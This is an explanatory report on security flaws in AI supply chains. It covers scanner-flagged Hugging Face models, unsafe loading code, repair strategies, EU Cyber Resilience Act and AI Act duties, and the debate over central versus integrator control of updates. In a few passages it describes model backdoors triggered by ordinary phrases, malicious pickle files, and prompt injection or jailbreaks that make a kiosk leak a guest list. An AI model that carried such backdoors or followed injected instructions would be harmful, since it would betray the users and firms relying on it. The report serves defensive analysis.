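A corrected model has to pass down the supply chain one step at a time. Suppose a software supplier fine-tuned a developer's model for hospitals, and a volunteer compressed the supplier's version. When the developer publishes corrected weights, the supplier has to repeat its fine-tuning on them and test the result. Then the volunteer has to compress the new model, and each hospital has to download it. If the supplier has gone out of business or lost its training data, the correction won't reach the volunteer or the hospitals.

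Some fine-tuned models are adapters, small files of changes that a program applies to the original model when loading both. A user can swap in a corrected original without waiting for the adapter's supplier. But the supplier trained the adapter on the old weights, so the combination needs testing and may perform worse.

### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the use of 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a scanner had flagged as unsafe. The list came from Insights DB, a database run by the security company Protect AI, as it stood in January 2026. It covers three kinds of threat:

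- code in the model file that runs when a program loads it;
- backdoors built into the model's architecture, which change its answers when a certain input appears;
- unsafe operations that run while the model is answering.

The list doesn't cover jailbreaks, so a model that readily helps with cyberattacks would not be on it if its file was clean.

The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also identified software packages from the same repositories. On Hugging Face, they used the labels that name a model's parent to find fine-tuned versions, and they searched the code of Spaces, the web applications that the site hosts.

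| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) had at least one | 419 fine-tuned models, downloaded 22,963 times |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A mention in code doesn't mean anyone is in danger. Hugging Face made the most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions, for testing software. This suggests the scanner flags risky files as well as hostile ones. When the researchers kept only Python files that weren't tests, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained. That filter also removed real uses in other languages, so 817 is too low a count of serious projects, but 5,040 is almost certainly too high.

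Apart from models for testing, the most used is lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating work. Its Hugging Face plug-in uses the model, and its published container images are built from that code. Someone who installs the finished image could easily miss a warning on the model's page.

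The study's evidence on inheritance is weaker. Only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models were flagged themselves. That could mean most flaws don't pass on, but most of the 24 models made from distilbert-student had never been scanned, and several of the scanned ones triggered warnings about pickle. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, just 57 had a parent that was also flagged, so most of them can't have inherited their problem from a parent known to be unsafe. These counts also depend on people labelling their models honestly and completely.

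### How programs load them

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how the Python programs used the flagged models. They replaced each model's name with the same marker, mapped how the marker moved through the program, and used a computer to find the most common structures. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others first passed it through a variable or one of their own functions, or loaded the model only if some condition was true. These conditions were practical, such as whether the file was already on the machine. None of the patterns included a check of the file's origin or contents.

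The search kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each software framework, so it could have missed a few careful developers. The result shows that such checks are uncommon but doesn't rule them out.

For the most-used frameworks, the researchers then compared each model's flaw with how the program loaded that model. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged 553 of them vulnerable. In 272 of these, the program used a loading function they considered to have no safeguard against hidden code. In another 261, the programmer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. The remaining 20 involved unsafe operations at run time.

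The 553 probably overstates the danger on up-to-date machines. The researchers counted calls to PyTorch's loading function that didn't mention its safety setting. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has turned that setting on by default, so leaving it out is dangerous only on older versions. Deliberately turning the setting off, as some of the programs did, is still dangerous. Reading the code also can't show whether anyone runs it.

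Other limits make the totals too low. A search of public GitHub repositories misses private company code and programs that read the model's name from a settings file stored elsewhere. Earlier research cited in the study found that scanners also miss some malicious files. The totals don't show whether developers adopted a model before or after the scanner flagged it, so they can't be used to calculate exposure windows.

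Nguyen and colleagues compare this with ordinary software, where tools such as Dependabot warn developers whose projects use a package with a known flaw. They say no comparable warning appears when a program loads a flagged model. Developers can pin a model to a specific revision on Hugging Face, which prevents anyone from swapping in a malicious file but also keeps them from receiving a corrected one. Without a warning, they have no reason to change the pin.

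The study suggests that Hugging Face's download functions would be a practical place for such a warning. Programs built on Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks mostly end up using the same few of them. If those functions checked the list of flagged models, many projects would get the warning without changing their own code.

### Isolating the component

Isolation, which means restricting who can reach a component and what the component can reach, is usually the quickest measure. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a case where isolation helps, although that flaw does have a fix. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, doesn't require a password by default. An attacker could send it a model file whose stated size was larger than its actual size, which made Ollama read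 past the end of the file's data into other parts of the program's memory. That memory could contain keys and other users' conversations. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. The article recommends upgrading and putting a firewall and a login check in front of every Ollama server. The firewall and login check would help even if there were no new version.

For Multi Model Server, the equivalent is to let only trusted staff load models, run the server under an account that can write to very few folders, and block its connections to the internal network. This is less convenient, because a team that used to load models on demand would have to send each one through an approved person or process.

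A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't help if the vulnerable program downloads the attack itself. The security company Striga found two flaws in how Ollama's Windows program updates itself, which together let an attacker run code on the machine and keep it there. Striga disclosed them on 27 January 2026 and published them after 90 days, when there was still no fix. The program starts when the user logs in and regularly checks for updates, so the user would have to stop these checks. But that would also block ordinary security updates, including any fix for these two flaws.

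### Filtering what goes in

A filter checks input before the vulnerable component receives it. An operator of Multi Model Server could write a short program that opens each archive, determines where each file would be extracted, and rejects the archive if any file would end up outside the models folder. Writing it would take perhaps a few days and would not require changing the server.

The filter and the server may read the same input differently, as happened with MLflow's path check. Even a filter that handles every path correctly doesn't protect against CVE-2026-115813, which needs its own check on download addresses.

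Filtering is very unlikely to stop a backdoor in a model unless someone knows the trigger, which can be any ordinary phrase. Blocking phrases at random would only annoy users.

### Replacing it

Of these measures, only replacement also deals with undiscovered flaws, provided someone maintains the new component. It usually takes the most work at the start. A firm leaving Multi Model Server has to repackage its models, rewrite the code that manages them, and test speed and memory use under normal traffic. The firm still needs to isolate the old server until the move is finished.

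Replacing an open model raises the same problems as moving off a pinned version, except that no retirement date forces the firm to act. The firm can keep running the old model for as long as it has a machine for it. A firm that fine-tuned the old model also has to fine-tune and test the replacement, which may be impossible if it didn't keep its training examples.

### Repairing it oneself

Ecosyste.ms lists Multi Model Server under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change the code and distribute the result. A firm with a competent Java programmer could copy the repository, add the kind of path check TorchServe uses, and run its own version within days. GitHub users had made 231 copies by January 2026, though nothing suggests any of them has become a maintained successor.

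Writing the patch takes less work than maintaining it. The firm has to watch for new flaws in the server and its dependencies, and it needs someone who still understands the code after the first programmer leaves. Its security scanner may keep reporting the flaw if the version number stays the same, or stop recognising the software if the firm renames it. Because the original repository is read-only, the firm can't contribute its fix there, so other users may each write the same check. A shared copy would save work, but users would have to decide whether to trust whoever maintains it.

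Being able to repair open-source software yourself is a real advantage over relying on a closed service. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers could not have fixed EchoLeak during the months it stayed open, but SGLang's operators could have patched their own servers while its maintainers left CERT/CC's messages unanswered. This mainly helps firms whose staff can read and change the code. A small business that installed an inference server by following a tutorial has the same legal right to repair it, but will probably have to switch it off or pay someone to fix it.

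One capable person can convert a model's pickle file to the safer safetensors format with little work and publish the result for everyone to download. Yet only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from distilbert-student had moved to safetensors.

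## What European law requires of each party

European law has begun to require some of these repairs. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. The AI Act (2024) covers AI systems and the general-purpose models behind many of them. Neither law sets a number of days for repairing a flaw, but both set deadlines for reporting certain events.

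### Who must repair a product

The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the work on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under its own name. An integrator that sells a device containing other people's AI software is therefore responsible for the whole device, including the parts it didn't write. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer has these duties:

- It must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and normally supply the updates free of charge.
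- It must provide security updates separately from feature updates where this is technically feasible.
- Where applicable, it must make security updates install automatically by default and let users opt out or postpone them.
- It must support the product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. Products with a longer expected life need longer support.
- If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maker or maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written.

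Separate security updates would help operators such as those running LiteLLM, because they have less to test when a fix arrives without new features. The rule will help less with flaws in a model's weights, because retraining can change many behaviours at once. The act also exempts components, and products for professional networks, from the automatic update requirement if users wouldn't reasonably expect such updates. This exemption is probably wise, given that automatic updating harmed LiteLLM's users in March.

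The duty to fix components matters most when the maintainers don't respond. SGLang's maintainers left CERT/CC's messages unanswered for weeks, but that would not have excused a manufacturer with SGLang in its product for leaving the flaw unfixed. A manufacturer can only fix a flaw it knows about, however. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests checking a component's update history and public vulnerability databases, but neither check would have reliably revealed SGLang's 2025 flaw, which had no CVE. Manufacturers must also keep a list of the components in their software, but the list need only cover direct dependencies. Code that a programmer copied from another project, as in ShadowMQ, might not appear on it.

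Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the repair duties unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. The exemption applies to each unit separately, so two identical devices sold a week apart could have different legal protection. A security update doesn't usually count as a substantial modification, so a manufacturer can usually keep patching an old device without bringing it under the new rules. It can also stop patching, but separate EU liability rules may still require it to pay compensation if missing security updates cause damage.

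### Reporting within 24 hours

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on sale. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability when they have reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents, such as an attack that puts malicious code into their product.

| Event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
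|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available |
| Severe incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notification |

The first two time limits start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. In the European Commission's guidance, awareness means reasonable certainty after an initial assessment, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

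Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one online platform. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), companies must fill in a web form because the platform does not yet have an interface for automatic submissions. A company that picks the wrong country's team may have to file again. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

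For 15 months, a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw but doesn't yet have to fix it under the act. Neither date appears to have moved. In September 2026 the Commission still gave 11 December 2027 as the start date for the main duties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

Most of the flaws researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot would not trigger a report, even today, because nobody knows of an attacker who used them. A malicious release like LiteLLM's fits the definition of a severe incident much better, because it puts harmful code into the product. A manufacturer that discovers such an incident now has 24 hours to send a warning.

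### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An amendment, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. According to LexBlog, AI in the second group is high-risk only if it is the regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

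Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must resist attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act specifically mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. This is the closest that either it or the Cyber Resilience Act comes to requiring a defence against prompt injection. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's, provided its manufacturer documents this. The company responsible for a high-risk system (its "provider" under the AI Act) must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

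Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must give integrators up-to-date documentation of what the model can do, its limitations and how to build it into a product. The required contents don't include known jailbreaks, security flaws or changes to a safety classifier, so an integrator could receive all the required documentation without learning that its model has a weakness. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their model is among the most capable.

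Developers of these most capable models must also test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets the deadline for the first report at 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so a researcher's demonstration of a jailbreak does not count as one by itself.

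### When an integrator becomes the provider

An integrator that sells an AI system under its own name is normally that system's provider from the start. A company also takes over responsibility for somebody else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

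Fine-tuning can also make an integrator the provider of a new general-purpose model. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (May 2025) noted that it was unclear how much fine-tuning this would take. Two months later, Commission guidelines suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Very few integrators will come near it, so most can fine-tune a large model without taking on the original developer's duties.

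### One firm under both laws

Suppose a fictional Danish firm, Velkomst, starts selling a reception kiosk in January 2028 that greets visitors and answers their questions. A small open-weights speech model runs on the device, in an open-source inference server that volunteers maintain. A relay service that Velkomst wrote sends harder questions to a much larger model on a cloud platform.

| Layer | Who must repair it | Reason |
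|---|---|---|
| Kiosk software | Velkomst | It is the manufacturer |
| Inference server on the kiosk | Velkomst, not the volunteers | It is a component of the kiosk |
| Speech model on the kiosk | Probably Velkomst | It is part of the kiosk, though the act defines software as "computer code" and weights are numbers |
| Relay service | Velkomst | The kiosk needs it, and Velkomst developed it |
| Large model and its classifier | No clear repair duty under the Cyber Resilience Act | Another company developed them as an online service |
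| Cloud platform's machines | The cloud platform | A separate directive, NIS2, covers the security of larger cloud companies |

The relay service is Velkomst's responsibility even if it runs on rented machines. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* applies the Commission's guidance to a similar device and concludes that responsibility depends on whether the manufacturer developed the software, or had it developed, and whether the product needs it to work, not on who operates it. A third party's general storage service normally doesn't meet these criteria, but the manufacturer still has to assess the risk of relying on it. The same reasoning should apply to the large model.

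Suppose that at 9am on Monday 6 March 2028, Velkomst confirms that attackers are using a flaw in the inference server to take over kiosks. It has until 9am on Tuesday to send the early warning and until 9am on Thursday to send the fuller notification. On Wednesday it switches off the vulnerable function in all its kiosks. This is a mitigating measure, so on a literal reading the final report is due by 22 March, even if the full patch takes longer. Velkomst must also warn its customers and tell the volunteers about the flaw. If the volunteers write a patch, Velkomst still has to deliver it to the kiosks.

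A jailbreak of the large model is harder to classify under the two laws. If a visitor can get the kiosk to read out the guest list, the kiosk has failed to protect confidential data, and Velkomst must act. It could block the model's access to the list. But it can't retrain the model, and neither law sets a deadline for the developer to do so. Velkomst would have to get the developer to agree to a deadline in its contract.

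Another problem is that cloud models don't last for the full five-year support period. On Microsoft's usual 18-month schedule, Velkomst would need at least four models in that time, even if it adopted each one on its launch day. It would have to test each one, and might have to repeat its formal assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act if a new model increased the security risk or changed the kiosk's purpose.

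The kiosk isn't high-risk under the AI Act as long as it only greets people. If Velkomst adds a feature that ranks job applicants as they arrive for interviews, the kiosk becomes a high-risk system and Velkomst becomes its provider. If a recruitment agency repurposes an ordinary kiosk to rank applicants, the agency becomes the provider instead.

### Where neither law clearly applies

A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidance that software does not become a product merely because users access it remotely. Microsoft 365 Copilot probably falls under the act when it works inside an installed copy of Word, since that Word feature depends on Microsoft's servers, but it may fall outside the act when used in a browser, even though one server-side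 fix would repair both. NIS2 requires larger cloud companies to manage vulnerabilities and report significant incidents, but it regulates the company's security as a whole and doesn't set repair times for individual flaws.

The Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on volunteers who maintain open-source software without making money from it, or on people who contribute code to somebody else's project. Organisations that support such projects over the long term, which the act calls stewards, have lighter duties than manufacturers. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, appears to be a steward. A steward can't be fined, but it must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, and it must report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development.

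Stewards' duty to report comes from an article that applies only from 11 December 2027, a date Help Net Security also gives. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers, which could suggest that they already have to report. Nobody has to repair a research project such as Sarathi-Serve unless a manufacturer builds it into a product, in which case the manufacturer must.

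European law is least clear about jailbreaks that don't endanger a product's data or functions. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that steals email seems to fit that definition, but a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon probably doesn't, because the product itself remains secure. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce such risks in general, but doesn't require them to fix a particular jailbreak. The industry's severity scales are voluntary and set no deadlines either.

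### Guidance, enforcement and objections

The Commission published its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, though national authorities will probably follow it. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the act and the AI Act fit together. Firms like Velkomst need that separate guidance because they have to work out for themselves whether a model's weights count as software.

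National authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act and can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either law for a slow repair or a late report, but the powers are still new. Public statistics may not appear until September 2028, when ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due.

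In April 2023, open-source organisations including the Eclipse Foundation warned that the first version of the Cyber Resilience Act would discourage open-source development by treating unpaid developers like commercial manufacturers. Lawmakers largely accepted this objection and added the exemption for unmonetised software and the lighter rules for stewards. The exemption is fair to volunteers, who never promised anyone support, but as a result the law does little for a company that installs their software directly for its own use.

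Security experts raised a different objection in an open letter that October. They feared that reporting unpatched flaws to governments within 24 hours would create a store of vulnerabilities that spies or criminals could steal. The final law's duty to report flaws covers only those that attackers are already using, but a leak could still show many more attackers how to exploit them. National teams can delay passing a report to other countries, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *CRA reporting*.

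Industry has complained more about unclear scope. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the act's introduction seemed to exclude cloud services, while its definitions could be read to include them. The 2026 guidance settles the simplest cases but leaves mixed ones such as Copilot unresolved. The Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed the final text in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), partly because it made routine security fixes less likely to trigger extra compliance work. This change is useful because a manufacturer that had to repeat its paperwork for every patch would have a reason to patch less often.

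### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to repair or report flaws. CISA's patching deadlines, such as the one for LiteLLM, bind only federal agencies, and the order that took Fable 5 offline was an export control. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. Both state laws target catastrophic harm, so they wouldn't cover most of the flaws that affect integrators. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has required makers of consumer connected devices to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the length of their security support, but they can choose how long that support lasts. Under a voluntary British code of practice from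 January 2025, AI developers should supply security updates where possible and notify the firms that run their systems. This is closer to what integrators need than the documentation the AI Act requires.

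## The argument over who should control updates

European law specifies who must repair a product, but mostly leaves open who should be able to change the copies already in use. One company can change them all in an integrated supply chain, while each integrator in a fragmented one decides when to accept a change. Supporters of each arrangement can point to serious failures of the other.

### The case for one controller

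Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, argued for central control in his 2016 essay *The ecosystem is moving*. He described email and similar systems as "frozen in time" because many independent operators run them and each has to adopt a change. WhatsApp, which one company controls, had just brought end-to-end encryption to more than a billion people through a software update. Microsoft makes a similar argument about its cloud services, where a central fix protects even customers who would never have installed a patch.

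The best reason for central control is that some firms have nobody who reads security notices, and their systems may stay vulnerable for years if they have to install updates themselves. Firms with a good security team lose little by installing their own.

Central control also removes handovers between companies. If a fix passes through four companies and each takes ten days to notice, adapt and test it, the last customer waits 40 days even though no single company was especially slow.

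### The case for letting integrators decide

The same control that lets a company repair every copy of an AI system also lets it break them. Cesarano and Monperrus complain that "first-party API providers can rewrite the served artifact unilaterally". They point to connections between the parts of an AI system that no software tool tracks, such as a search index's dependence on the model that converted its documents into numbers.

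Suppose a provider replaces that conversion model with a better one under the same name. The integrator's stored documents still have numbers from the old model, while each new search uses numbers from the new one. The search returns the wrong documents without producing an error. The provider doesn't know the index exists, so only the integrator could have caught the problem, by testing the new model first.

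Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), warn that when many products share one model, "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". They also see a benefit in this sharing, which they call "powerful leverage". Neither paper says integrators should control every update. Cesarano and Monperrus mainly want tools that let integrators verify a change, trace its effects and reverse it.

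An integrator that controls its own updates can refuse a harmful change or move to another supplier. But this only helps if somebody at the firm is paying attention. An attacker can exploit unfixed flaws in an old model whether the firm pinned it after careful testing or forgot about it.

### What the Android and Apple comparison measures

Apple writes the iPhone's operating system and sends each update directly to all supported phones on the same day. An Android fix usually goes from Google to the phone's manufacturer, which adapts it, and in the United States a mobile carrier may also have to approve it.

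Jones, Yen and colleagues measured the Android delays in *Deploying Android Security Updates* (2020). They used records from Android, manufacturers and the four largest US carriers from August 2015 to December 2019. They also analysed 152 million anonymised web requests from 9.1 million users of a US social network to see when people's phones were updated. Most of the delay came before owners had anything to install. Manufacturers and carriers took a median of 24 days to start rolling out a security update, and phones took a median of 11 more days to install it.

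Google had meanwhile tried to shorten the wait. Project Treble, introduced in 2017, separated the code for a phone's chips from the rest of Android, so manufacturers had less to adapt. Updates for Treble phones came out seven days sooner on average, but still took 19 days. Project Mainline, introduced in 2019, lets Google update some parts of Android without going through the manufacturer.

Mainline supports the case for central control, because Google sped up updates by taking over part of the manufacturers' job. But Treble cut the average delay by about a quarter while leaving manufacturers in charge, so clearer boundaries between the layers can help even if nobody gives up control.

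Apple's advantage is in distributing fixes, but it still has to write them, which can take months. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, publishes the dates for its own reports. The table uses the team's *Reporting Transparency* data, as of 3 November 2026, for flaws reported that year.

| Product | Flaws fixed | Days from report to fix | First protected device |
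|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, a font library | 4 | 0 to 4 | No dates recorded |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 7 to 31 | No dates recorded |
| Microsoft Windows | 2 | 8 and 19 | Same day as the fix |
| Oracle VirtualBox | 5 | 36 | Same day as the fix |
| Apple | 11 | 20 to 73 | Same day for one; no date for ten |
| Samsung Mobile | 8 | 36 to 77 | No dates recorded |

Apple's median fix time was 60 days, while FreeType's maintainers never took longer than four. This comparison makes the open-source projects look faster than they were, because their fix dates usually mark when corrected code reached the public repository, while Microsoft's mark when users could install the update.

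### Project Zero and the missing middle

Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the delay between an upstream fix and its arrival in other companies' products. People usually measure the patch gap from the day users can get an update, which leaves out this earlier delay. He writes that, for the user, a flaw is "only fixed when they download the update and install it on their device".

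A flaw in Dolby's audio decoder, which an attacker could use without the victim clicking on anything, shows how long a fix can take to reach users. Google Project Zero (2026) needed less than two days to find the flaw. Dolby had a fix by 18 September 2025, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*. But the flaw remained across Android until January 2026, according to Google Project Zero's *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 10*.

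Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the fix arrives in time, it waits another 30 days so users can install it. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it also announces each report within about a week of sending it to the company. The announcement gives the company, the product and the 90-day deadline, but no technical details. Willis hopes that companies using the product will then ask their supplier about the fix and prepare to ship it.

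Willis expects more public attention on unfixed flaws but doesn't think the announcements will help attackers. That seems right for most products, since everybody already assumes that Windows, for example, has undiscovered flaws. An attacker could learn more from a notice about a small component, because there is less code to search. The trial may also bring unwelcome attention to companies with no downstream firms to warn. Willis accepts this because those companies receive only a minority of the team's reports.

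It is hard to tell whether the trial has shortened the gap, because the tracker has a date for the first protected device for only 11 of the 57 flaws from 2026 that were fixed by early November. In all 11 cases, that date was the day of the fix. Even a team set up to follow fixes doesn't know when the other 46 fixes reached a user. One of the few measured gaps is from 2025, when a Samsung fix of 7 October took three weeks to reach the first known phone.

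Project Zero's records are also evidence against central control. Google designs Pixel phones, writes their software and delivers their updates, yet it took 199 to 201 days to fix three flaws in BigWave, a Pixel video driver. On 3 November 2026, five of the six reports past their 90-day deadline concerned Pixel or Android. Two of the Pixel flaws had been open for 231 days.

A later Pixel driver flaw took only 71 days to fix. Google rated it as high severity from the start, whereas it had first rated an equally dangerous BigWave flaw as moderate (Google Project Zero, 2026). Google controlled the phones in both cases, so it probably fixed the later flaw faster because it took the report more seriously. Similarly, Copilot repairs took months because Microsoft didn't have a fix, although it could have distributed one almost at once.

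### When the central update is the problem

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon tried to read a 21st piece of input where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines and hospitals.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Some customers had stayed a version or two behind to avoid this kind of accident. But that setting applied only to the Falcon program itself, not to the frequently released files it uses to detect new attacks. CrowdStrike later promised to release those files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them.

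CrowdStrike had a good reason to send the files quickly, since a customer who waits a week for information about a new attack may get it too late. Its mistake was sending a file to everyone before trying it on a small group. A company can fully control updates and still release them gradually.

A fault in a shared AI service can also reach many customers. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a problem in Vertex AI that sent a limited number of answers from certain third-party models to the wrong recipients. Google's own models were unaffected. An integrator using one of those third-party models through Vertex AI could have tested it thoroughly and still been affected, because the fault was in the service that delivered the answers.

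Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list several recent outages, including a halt to US flights after a router upgrade. They conclude that in cybersecurity "the cure has been worse than the disease". This goes too far, because nobody reports the break-ins that successful upgrades prevent, so a list of outages can't show whether upgrades do more harm than the attacks they guard against. The paper also gives a narrower, sensible warning that more of these failures are likely if AI tools write urgent changes faster than people can review them.

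### Fireworks and three of its customers

Fireworks AI runs open-weights models for other companies. In November 2026, news spread that attackers had stolen data belonging to Uber, Notion and Cursor, three of its customers. The companies' statements confirm the thefts, which took place in October or came to light soon afterwards.

Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials on 6 October. In a second incident on 24 October, attackers got into its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted those machines. David (2026) cautions in *Fireworks AI Breach* that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

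Uber lost drivers' licence details. State filings had listed nearly 7,900 affected people by mid-November, according to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). Inc. Russia puts the total at almost 150,000 drivers, which the filings don't confirm. Notion lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the company had given Fireworks a key to a store of data from coding sessions. Attackers obtained the key and used other credentials they found in the data to get into more of Cursor's systems. On 29 October they put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 people.

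This was a theft of data and keys, and Fireworks said its service for running models was unaffected, so the incident is weak evidence about who should control updates. It does show that three products that users would see as unrelated depended on the same supplier. Dividing an AI system among several companies doesn't spread the risk much if many integrators choose the same host.

Dividing a service among several companies also gives more of them access to the data. An integrated company can keep customers' data and keys on its own systems, whereas Uber, Notion and Cursor had each shared data with an outside firm. Being able to leave that firm helped all three, though it couldn't recover what the attackers had already taken. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that Uber cut its data connections once it learned of the breach on 9 October. *Fireworks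 AI incident* (2026), published by Notion, says the company disconnected by the morning after its first warning. Cursor moved all its model traffic elsewhere. An open model makes moving easier because another host can run the same weights.

Cursor also benefited from dividing control within the company. It releases the editor from a separate system that the attackers never reached. If the stolen credentials had worked there too, the attackers could have sent out the malware as an official Cursor update.

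### Where the comparison with phones fails

A phone company has to get new software onto millions of devices that other people own, whereas the operator of a hosted model can fix it on the server. Much of Apple's advantage over Android in delivering updates therefore doesn't apply to hosted models. Anthropic's repaired Fable 5 reached at least some customers through Amazon, GitHub and Vercel within about a day, even though those companies are separate from Anthropic.

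The comparison works much better for software that firms run themselves. An operator of LiteLLM or a downloaded model has to find out about a fix and install it, much as an Android manufacturer does. Most of the delay that central control removed from phones doesn't exist for a hosted model, so using the Android figures would exaggerate the benefit of having one company own the model, the cloud and the product.

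A good phone patch fixes a vulnerability without disrupting the owner's apps, but new model weights can change every answer, which is why integrators pin versions. The evidence from phones measures the benefit of fast updates but leaves out most of this disruption.

It also barely addresses how to reverse a bad update. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair crashed computers one at a time. A bad update to a hosted model is usually easier to reverse than one to installed software, though it can be harder to notice.

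### Separating security from behaviour

One compromise is for the operator to control security changes and the integrator to control everything else. Apple tried something similar in 2023 with Rapid Security Responses, small updates containing only security fixes, which users could remove. That July, one update stopped some websites from displaying properly. Apple withdrew it and released a corrected version within days.

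With AI, the nearest equivalent is to keep the weights fixed and update the safety classifier, but that can change behaviour too, as Fable 5's users found.

Operators could reduce that problem by giving integrators a test account with the new classifier a few days before switching everyone over, so integrators could report new refusals. In an emergency, operators could switch everyone first and keep the old classifier only for comparison, on accounts that can't serve the public.

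### Staged releases and emergency overrides

Suppose an operator with a million servers releases an update in stages, and any serious fault shows up within four hours. The operator updates 1% of the servers, then another 9% four hours later, and the remaining 90% four hours after that. If the first group crashes, 10,000 servers fail instead of a million. If the fix works, the average server gets it about seven and a half hours later than if the operator had updated them all at once (0.09 × 4 + 0.90 × 8 = 7.56).

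Releasing an update in stages is usually worth the delay. The first recorded attack on LMDeploy came twelve and a half hours after the advisory, so even the last group would have been protected in time, though not by much. Staging works best for catching updates that cause crashes. It is less useful when an update makes a model slightly worse at one task, because that may take weeks to notice.

With an emergency override, integrators would control normal updates, but the operator could force a change when attackers are already using a flaw. It is hard to decide what counts as an emergency. An operator that decides alone may be tempted to force changes for its own convenience, but requiring every customer's consent would defeat the purpose of the override. A contract could limit the power to confirmed attacks and require the operator to explain each use afterwards.

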